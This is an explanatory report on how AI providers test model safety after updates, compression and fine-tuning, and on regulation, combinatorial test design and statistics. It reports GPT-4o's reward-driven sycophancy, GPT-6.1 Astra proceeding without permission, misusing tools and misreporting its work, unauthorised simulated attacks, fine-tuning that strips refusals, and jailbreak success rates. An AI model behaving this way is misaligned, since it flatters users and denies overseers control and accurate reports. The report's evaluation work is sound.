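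Closed models have the same problem when unofficial resellers offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official ones. Such a difference does not show which version is safer. Versions that match on ordinary questions may still refuse different requests, so a customer who cares about refusals needs to include harmful requests in the comparison.

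### What each party can test

A provider that keeps its weights private can test its model on every chip and cloud platform it uses, and can keep testing it after launch. One that publishes its weights can't test compression methods that don't exist yet, or know which system prompt, engine and settings a host will choose. It can still test the original and the most popular compressed formats on the main engines, and publish the original's answers to a set of safety prompts for others to compare against.

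The host can test that exact combination. Sending about 330 harmful requests in Arabic to both versions would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Qwen's with GPTQ. Someone who runs a compressed model at home can run a smaller version of this test. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the engine, its version, the weight format and the settings along with the results. A host's customers usually can't see all of these, so Pape and colleagues advise them to record the date and repeat important tests.

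Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on just 10 harmless conversations with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 42.3% with 4-bit weights and to 41.7% with 8-bit weights. The two results are close, so fine-tuning probably contributed more to the increase than compression did. With 10 harmful examples and 4-bit weights, the rate reached 85.3%. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can rerun its safety tests on each customer's version before deploying it. Anyone who downloads public weights can deliberately remove the refusals and skip the tests, so before publishing weights, a provider should judge the risk mainly by what a helpful-only version can do.

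## Updates and the duty to test again

Providers keep changing models after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, updated it on 7 October and, according to the list in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, updated it again on 29 October. A developer who chose Luna in September could have been using its third version by the end of October. Providers also rewrite system prompts, retune classifiers and add tools, often without changing the model's name. After each change, the old test results are for a slightly different system, and the provider has to decide whether the difference is large enough to justify testing again.

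### Short reports for small releases

For a modest update, OpenAI often publishes an addendum, a short report that refers to an earlier system card and adds results from selected tests. In a typical one, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI described the safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's and reran its tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks and harmful images. It continued to treat the models as High risk in biology and chemistry, and used tests of near-final snapshots to rule out the High level in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

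OpenAI reported how GPT-5.1 Instant compared with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model did better than the August 2025 version in every category of disallowed content, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). The October version is the better baseline for judging what the update changes for existing users because it was more recent.

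OpenAI also measured bad responses in A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and compare their conversations with everyone else's. It cautioned that the results had wide error bars because such responses are very rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a bad response and an update doubled that rate, OpenAI would need about 235,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

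Recent updates have included more testing. For the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI reported on multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, factual errors and whether the models obey restrictions. For GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI published a full system card that covers both the High and Critical levels in biology. The version number alone is therefore a poor guide to how much OpenAI tested.

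Comparing each release only with the last can miss a slow decline, and OpenAI's Instant models may be an example. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores for four successive versions on difficult conversations. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policy.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
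| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

OpenAI found that the latest drops in the first two categories were statistically significant, but called GPT-5.5 comparable to GPT-5.3 on content involving minors. However, the score in that category had dropped with every release, and the failure rate had risen from 7.6% to 19.0%. The prompts are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Running the same paired test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 would show whether the total drop was larger than chance would explain.

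OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite the significant regressions. It added a filter outside the model for graphic sexual content and limited exposure to gore for users it believed to be under 18. It described no comparable measure against gore for adults, although the failure rate for gore had more than doubled. A rule requiring new tests has little effect unless the provider also decides what result would stop a release.

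The settings used in a test affect which later changes require another test. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 Instant's hacking ability at the "xhigh" reasoning effort, although it deployed the model at low effort, so raising the effort later would not require new hacking tests. For the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests of the model's behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting on offer, because most people use it. Paying users could choose higher settings with a slider, but the published safety scores did not cover those settings, which would require new tests.

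### Triggers in the companies' frameworks

Most large AI companies have a safety policy that sets out when they assess severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests among the elements these policies share. The details differ, and some triggers for testing have become less exact.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. These can include a major change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, or a small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Because OpenAI releases models often, it relies on tests it can repeat quickly and occasionally runs deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid.

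Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced these thresholds with a risk report every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis.

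The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

All three policies rely heavily on changes in capability to trigger new tests, which makes sense for weapons and hacking. But a model's behaviour can change even when its capabilities don't, so a trigger based only on capability would miss a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable.

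A rule that requires retesting only when an update has large effects is also circular, because the provider has to measure the effects to know whether they are large. Quick tests after every update can solve this problem for the behaviours they cover. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed what can happen when the tests leave out a behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

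Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, had experts talk to the model, checked for serious dangers and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

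A combination of changes seems to have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had tried to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so both the new reward and the user trial could have favoured flattery.

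The benchmark did not cover the behaviour that went wrong, so testing the same update more often would not have helped. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its launch tests and letting concerns about honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when the metrics are good. It had explained little about this update because it considered it minor, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

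### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI handled a later update differently, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

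Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that in tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done.

It had also become more persistent, which would have counted as progress on a productivity test. Jain said that it was less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. She described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also reports that the model had become more persistent.

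According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulated software supply chain. If OpenAI had required GPT-6.1 Astra only to match its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on that test, it would have accepted the earlier decline in safety.

OpenAI was better prepared than it had been with GPT-4o, because it had tests for the behaviour and stopped the release because of the results. Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's judgement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not be responsible for such decisions. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute similarly calls for independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety.

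OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process as it stood in November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

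SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. Each company therefore largely sets its own threshold, though it must follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The range of risks covered is also narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, covers risks such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A version that flattered users, as GPT-4o did, probably wouldn't require a catastrophic-risk report on that basis alone.

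New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. Unlike California's law, it requires large developers to register, and it sets a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could be especially useful for updates if they examine how a company has applied its own definition of a substantial modification.

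The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more detailed triggers. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report also covers the model's versions and how their safeguards and risks differ. The signatory also has to consider how the model is deployed, such as the software around it and the computing power available when it runs.

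A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and material changes in how people use the model or which systems it runs in. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the new version, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

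The Code also requires updated reports on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. OpenAI has built these rules into its own framework and records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model's risks might no longer hold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will also revise a model's report if further training changes its capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

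On a plain reading, the common kinds of update fall under the two sets of rules as follows.

| Change | California's SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Counts if substantial under the developer's criteria | Counts if it materially undermines the earlier risk case |
| Higher reasoning setting | Probably does not count unless the developer's criteria include it | Can count; more computing power per answer is a listed example |
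| New tools or agent product | Probably does not count unless the developer's criteria include it | Can count; both are listed examples |
| New system prompt | Probably does not count | Not a listed example, but counts if it materially undermines the risk case |
| Access tier with looser safeguards | Probably does not count unless the developer's criteria include it | The report must describe the difference; a new assessment is due if the risk case no longer holds |

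The difference arises because SB 53's requirement depends on whether the developer has modified the model, whereas the Code's depends on whether the reasons for accepting the model's risks still apply. A looser access tier leaves the weights unchanged but can remove a safeguard that the original assessment relied on.

The Code also lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, compared with a reference model that has already gone through the full process. To do so, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known difference in abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

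The rule about scores resembles OpenAI's reason for exempting GPT-6 Luna from some biology tests, and refusals can distort both. The condition about tendencies and safeguards is a useful addition.

### Broad and narrow triggers

The case for testing after almost every change is that small changes have caused serious failures. The GPT-4o update was one of several routine updates. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* recalls that xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages in July 2025 after a system update meant to make it less "politically correct". xAI blamed outdated instructions in the software around the bot, which were active for 16 hours, and not the underlying model. Anthropic's serving faults that summer did not involve retraining either, so a rule that required testing only for new weights would have missed both problems.

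Broad triggers for retesting also catch changes that are harmful only in combination. If each adjustment to GPT-4o looked beneficial on its own, a rule that exempted small changes individually could have exempted them all. Testing the combined version is the only reliable way to find such interactions, and it works only if the tests cover the behaviour they affect.

Frequent testing adds costs and produces false alarms. Suppose a provider checks every update in 20 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of showing a regression that isn't real. An update that changed nothing would still fail at least one check 64% of the time. Engineers would have to investigate most updates, and might start to dismiss the warnings. Stricter statistical thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but the provider would then need more prompts to detect real declines.

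Delay can be dangerous when the update is a safety fix. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update of 3 October 2025, which helped ChatGPT recognise and support people in distress, reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. While the old version stayed in use, people in distress would therefore have received roughly three to five times as many inadequate responses. OpenAI deployed the update first and published the addendum 24 days later. This avoided a delay for users, but outsiders had to wait for evidence that the fix worked.

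If only new weights trigger a full assessment, and that assessment is costly, a provider could also have a reason to fix a weakness with a system prompt or a filter even when more training would be the better repair. Developers who use the API might not get that fix, just as they don't get the claude.ai prompt. A rule that covers prompts and filters too would remove this incentive, but it would slow the quickest repairs.

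For urgent fixes, a provider could run a short set of tests before release and the full set immediately afterwards, keeping the old version ready to restore. The short set should cover more than the behaviour the fix is meant to improve, since fixing one problem can cause another. This approach works only for changes that the provider can reverse. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update from ChatGPT within days, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

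## Testing when there are too many combinations

A provider that must retest a changed system still has to decide how many versions to test. Suppose it sells a model in 3 sizes, with 5 reasoning efforts, on 2 surfaces, at 4 safeguard levels, in 7 languages and inside 3 harnesses. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 combinations. At 1,000 prompts each, the provider would have to collect and grade 2.52 million responses.

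Running 2.52 million single-message tests with an automatic grader is expensive but possible. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses at Stanford University for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* Reading the failures is harder. If 1% of the 2.52 million tests failed, there would be 25,200 responses to read, which would take 840 hours at two minutes each. Testing agents would take 48 years of computer time at ten minutes per run, though a provider can do many runs at once. Every update could require repeating all of this work.

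The count is also low for a real product. One more setting with two values, such as web search on or off, doubles it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) crossed 8 kinds of system prompt with 3 levels of clarity and 3 wordings, which makes 72 variations of the system prompt alone.

### When settings interact

The plan that takes the least work is to start from the default configuration and change one setting at a time. For the invented product, this takes 19 tests, one for the default and 18 for the alternatives. The plan works if each change has the same effect whatever the other settings are. Settings interact when the effect of one depends on another, as in these invented failure rates.

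| | Default harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 2% |
| Arabic | 2% | 20% |

A provider that changed one setting at a time would test three of the four combinations, find no rate above 2%, and never test Arabic in the new harness. If the two effects had been additive, the fourth rate would have been 3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of language on safety depended on the model. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest, but Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful requests in English and only 12.3% in Bengali. Of the 61 configurations in the study, 22 failed most often in English. A provider that measured the effect of language on one model and applied it to another could be wrong even about whether a given language makes unsafe answers more or less likely.

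An interaction can also make a system look safer. *SafeStart* (2026) examines models that divide their work among many small sub-networks and use only some of them for each word. Using slightly fewer sub-networks made such a model less likely to give unsafe answers to some jailbreak prompts, but made no difference for plain harmful requests. Using far fewer made it much less safe on both.

Two settings can be worse together than either is alone without interacting, because their separate effects add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied how audits can mistake this for an interaction when they test how language models judge people with several identities, such as a gender and a religion. A common rule flags a pair of identities if the model's answers about the pair are further from the average than its answers about each identity separately. On 150 artificial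 datasets with no interactions, this rule flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs. A method that compared each pair with the sum of its separate effects, and corrected for the number of tests, flagged an average of 0.09.

An added effect can harm users as much as an interaction, but the provider can predict added effects from tests of single settings, while it has to test combinations to find interactions. Whether a result counts as an interaction also depends on whether effects are expected to add or multiply. Two changes that each double a 1% failure rate would give 3% if they added and 4% if they multiplied, so an observed rate of 4% is an interaction only if effects are expected to add. The 20% in the table is far above both figures.

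In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much one-at-a-time testing can miss. They asked four models 1,500 questions about images. They altered the image in 20 ways, such as blurring it by different amounts, and the wording in 20 ways, such as adding typos, then tried all 400 combinations. Each of the two Qwen models correctly answered hundreds of the questions both in their original form and under all 40 single changes. But one model got 29% of those questions wrong in at least one combination, and the other got 26% wrong.

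Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on these questions failed. If the first Qwen model's failures had been independent and occurred at the same rate, about 87% of its questions would have failed at least once. Only 29% did, so the failures were concentrated on a minority of vulnerable questions. The study measured accuracy, not safety, in models with at most 8 billion weights, but a provider could check refusals the same way, by following each harmful request through all the combinations.

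### Covering every pair of settings

A covering array is a table of tests in which, for any two settings, every pair of values appears at least once. With three settings of two values each, four tests are enough.

| Test | Effort | Language | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | English | A |
| 2 | Low | Arabic | B |
| 3 | High | English | B |
| 4 | High | Arabic | A |

These are half of the eight combinations, but they contain all 12 pairs of settings. They would still miss a failure that occurs only when low effort, Arabic and harness A are combined.

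The cause of a failure can also be ambiguous. If tests 2 and 3 went badly, the cause might be harness B, or low effort might be worse in Arabic and high effort worse in English. Statisticians call this aliasing. Repeating the same tests would reduce the noise but would not show which explanation is right. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) accepted aliasing in order to test only 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small language model's design and training.

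The mathematics is older than its use in software. Sloane's 1993 report, *Covering Arrays and Intersecting Codes*, credits Rényi, Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer with solving the pairwise problem for settings with two values, and mentions circuit testing as a use. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a tool that generates such tests for software. Its example is a telephone switch with four settings of three values each, or 81 combinations. Nine tests that changed one setting at a time covered 30 of the 54 pairs of values, while nine better-chosen tests covered all 54.

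The invented AI product has 232 pairs, and its 19 one-at-a-time tests would cover 105 of them, or 45%. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives a lower bound on the number of tests in a full pairwise table, found by multiplying the two largest numbers of values. Here that is 7 × 5 = 35, because every language has to appear with every effort level. For this product, 35 tests are also enough, although NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest possible table size is generally unknown.

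At 1,000 prompts each, the 35 tests would take 35,000 responses, or 1.4% of the full set. Each language would appear in five tests and each effort level in seven, so the provider would also get a fairly precise average for each. However, the tests would miss most combinations of language, effort and harness. There are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 of these, and each test covers only one, so 35 tests can cover at most a third. Covering every combination of any three settings would take at least 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 tests.

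### Evidence from ordinary software

The case for pairwise testing rests on records of past software failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reviewed several collections of these records. Testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, over 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions to trigger them, and none needed more than six.

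Pairwise testing did less well on planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it found over 80% of two types of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends covering groups of four to six settings. For the invented product, covering groups of four would take at least 420 tests, and covering groups of six would take all 2,520.

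*TestifAI* (2026) points out that this kind of testing assumes that most failures involve only a few settings. That is plausible for a program whose failures often come from a few lines of code that check a few conditions. There is less reason to expect it of a language model, whose answer depends on its whole input and a very large number of weights. A faulty program also tends to fail whenever the conditions for the fault are met, whereas a model may fail once in 200 attempts, so each combination needs many prompts. Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose settings have few values. Long conversations and agent tasks are sequences of events, and a prompt can have almost any wording.

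Wan and Wang tested covering arrays directly. They took the questions that had passed every change on its own but failed some combination of changes, and counted how many each method would find with 25 combined tests per question.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
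| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest changes. That rule is less useful for the invented product, because languages and harnesses have no natural order of strength, and the most dangerous reasoning effort may be the highest, the lowest or one in between.

Pairwise testing is still a good way to find faults in the ordinary software around a model. For example, a harness might drop the system prompt on one surface, or an engineer might forget to connect a classifier at one safeguard level. Such faults usually depend on few settings and affect many requests, so even 50 prompts per combination would often reveal them.

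### False alarms and missed regressions

False alarms become a much bigger problem when a provider tests all 2,520 combinations before and after an update. At the usual 5% significance level, it can expect about 126 significant differences (2,520 × 0.05) even if nothing has changed. About half would look like regressions and the rest like improvements. Because the comparisons share prompts and weights, false alarms tend to cluster, so some updates would produce far more than 126 and others far fewer.

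The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 2,520 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if one that large would arise by chance at most about once in 50,000 comparisons. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm across the whole set to at most 5%, but it reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons requires about 2.11 times as many test items. The same calculation for 2,520 comparisons gives about 3.3 times as many.

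False-discovery-rate control allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each comparison's p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q,

where i is the rank and q is the accepted share of false alarms. That comparison and all those ranked before it count as significant. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), 77 of 166 tests passed with q at 5%. The limit at rank 77 was 77/166 × 0.05 = 0.0232, and the p-value there was 0.0228. About four of the 77 could be false, but the method cannot identify which.

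To see the trade-off, suppose an update lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 97% in 100 of the 2,520 combinations and leaves the rest unchanged. With 1,000 prompts per version in each combination, the average results would be roughly as follows.

| Rule | Real regressions found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89 | 121 |
| False discovery rate of 20% | 69 | 16 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 46 | 2 |
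| Bonferroni | 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| No correction, then a retest of every alarm | 80 | 3 |

Bonferroni would miss 86 of the 100 regressions, even though failures had tripled in each. It suits a claim that has to be right every time, such as a published statement that a particular combination got worse. Before a release, missing a regression is usually worse than running a few extra tests.

Retesting works best here. The provider sends 1,000 new prompts to both versions in each of the 210 flagged combinations and keeps only the alarms that recur in the same direction. This adds about 8% to the number of responses. The prompts must be new because the old ones would tend to reproduce the same chance difference.

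A provider can also apply the correction separately within groups of comparisons. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) treats 252 comparisons as its main group and applies the correction to its other questions separately. If the provider put 35 combinations of special concern in their own group, a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect a fall from 99% to 97% in any given combination about half the time, compared with 14% of the time in the full set. The provider has to define the groups before it sees the results, as with a non-inferiority margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the measures and cut-offs in advance and reporting every configuration tested, including those with unfavourable results.

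### Ways to spend a limited budget

Testing in proportion to user traffic makes sense for accidental harm, since a fault in the default chat app would affect the most people. Covering arrays instead give rare combinations as much attention as common ones. In the pairwise plan of Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the telephone calls failed to connect, which is unlike normal use. They suggested running such a plan alongside tests that reflect normal use. Traffic is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers can seek out a weak combination even if it receives only 0.1% of the traffic, and the weakness is open to any of them who can select that combination.

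A provider can instead test more thoroughly where failures would be most severe. The AETG tool lets testers cover a few important settings in more depth than the rest. For biological weapons, the provider could test all 105 combinations of language, effort and harness, and use the 35 pairwise tests for less dangerous subjects.

Severe risks may also require more kinds of test, as well as more combinations. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested a broad range of risks rather than any one exhaustively in their safety report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8 and three other models. GPT-5.2 scored 91.59% on ordinary text benchmarks but 54.26% under jailbreak attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast came last of five models on the benchmarks, with 66.60%, but second under attack, with 46.39%. Running the ordinary benchmarks on more configurations would not have shown how the models performed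 under attack.

Testing by novelty means focusing on combinations that contain something new. If one of the three harnesses is new, 840 combinations include it. Seven tests are enough to pair it with every value of every other setting, and 35 would cover every triple of values that includes it. This works efficiently for launching a new product on an existing model, but it doesn't narrow the testing when the weights are new, because every combination is then new.

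*RefusalBench* (2026) ran its whole benchmark of biology requests with one neutral system prompt, then tested four other prompts on a representative subset. A provider could do the same with any setting it expects not to affect the results, and extend the test if the subset shows a difference.

An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next, which suits a provider looking for the worst configuration. Suppose one of the 2,520 combinations fails on 10% of harmful requests and the others on 1%. The provider sends 20 prompts to each, for a total of 50,400 responses. The bad combination has an 88% chance of failing at least once, compared with 18% for each of the others. The provider then sends 100 more prompts to each of the roughly 460 combinations that failed, and investigates those with at least five new failures. The search would catch the bad combination about 86% of the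 time and would also raise one or two false alarms. It would need less than 4% of the responses required for the full set.

The search would work much less well if the bad combination failed on only 2% of requests. Bad luck also tends to exaggerate the worst score in a search, so the provider needs fresh prompts to measure that combination's real failure rate.

Past results can make a search faster. In Wan and Wang's study, testing in an order learned from other models found about 70% of the vulnerable questions within ten combined tests per question, compared with about 30% when the strongest changes came first. By 200 tests per question, the advantage had almost disappeared. Collecting the other models' results from scratch would have taken 327,000 to 420,000 calls, but a provider that has tested earlier models already has such results. A learned order could also steer testers away from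 weaknesses that none of the earlier models had.

### Pooling results in a statistical model

A statistical model can use results from tested combinations to predict the others. Zhang and colleagues adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Their model estimates the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

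where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general resistance to harmful requests is θ, and δ adjusts it for a particular language. On the other side, β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ the general difficulty of the language, and τ the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

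Zhang and colleagues hid some of the results and tested how well the formula predicted them, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of safe and unsafe answers. With a random fifth of the results hidden, the formula scored 0.939, compared with 0.894 for the best simple method. With a whole language hidden, it scored 0.875, while methods that relied on past rates for each language did no better than guessing. With a whole model family hidden, it scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 for a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language. Pooling therefore seems more useful for filling gaps in the testing of familiar models than for predicting how safe a model from a new family will be.

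A provider that plans to pool results should test many combinations with few prompts each. For the invented product, a statistical model with a separate effect for each setting and each pair of settings has 146 numbers to estimate, so it needs results from at least 146 combinations. The 35-test covering array would be too small, however many prompts each test contained. The same 35,000 responses could instead cover 350 combinations with 100 prompts each.

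Pooling can also hide the failures that a provider most needs to find. A statistical model that includes only pairwise interactions will predict an ordinary failure rate for a combination in which three settings interact badly. *TestifAI* identifies predicting such larger combinations as the main challenge. Averaging over benchmarks has a similar weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* pooled its results in a regression, but the effect of the scaffold varied widely between benchmarks.

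The provider can check its predictions on combinations chosen at random, which also gives an unbiased estimate of how many bad combinations remain. If 100 random combinations all pass, and the tests are long enough to detect a bad one, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% bad combinations, or roughly 75 of the 2,520.

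## What a passed benchmark does not show

Suppose a provider ran its safety benchmark on all 2,520 combinations of the invented product, and every one passed. The value of that result depends on how likely an unsafe combination is to fail. Say a safe combination passes 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time because the benchmark contains few examples of its weakness. If the provider thought beforehand that a combination had a 10% chance of being unsafe, a pass should lower that only to about 9%, while a failure should raise it to about 31%.

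Running the same prompts on more configurations won't reveal a weakness that those prompts don't test for. OpenAI's launch tests would have missed GPT-4o's flattery in any language and at any setting, because none of them measured it.

### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when recent models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason. It had already introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set of tests of how models respond to harmful requests, because scores on the standard tests were clustered near the maximum.

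A near-perfect score can mean that the model has become safe or that the test has become too easy. On OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous generation. If every attempt had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. That was an improvement on the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these harder attacks left much more room for improvement than OpenAI's test did.

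In tests of dangerous capabilities, a high score is the bad result, and saturation can hide further increases in capability. thezvi notes that Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. A more dangerous successor could therefore score about the same.

### Tests made from old mistakes

One way to make a harder test is to collect cases that existing models get wrong. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks and its simulated conversations about mental health this way. For its test of factual errors, it used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake.

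As with the jailbreak prompts, a test built from an old model's failures favours new models even if they are no safer. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 500 of 10,000 requests, with 200 failures in common. The old model would score 0% on a test made from its 500 failures, and the new one would score 60%. The new model's other 300 failures would not be in the test, so the provider would see a large improvement and none of the new problems. Drawing the test from both models' failures would remove the advantage, but someone would first have to find the new model's failures.

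### Test material in training

A model can also pass because its training included the test items or very similar ones. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, so it used an attacker it had kept out of training to write half of its jailbreak prompts.

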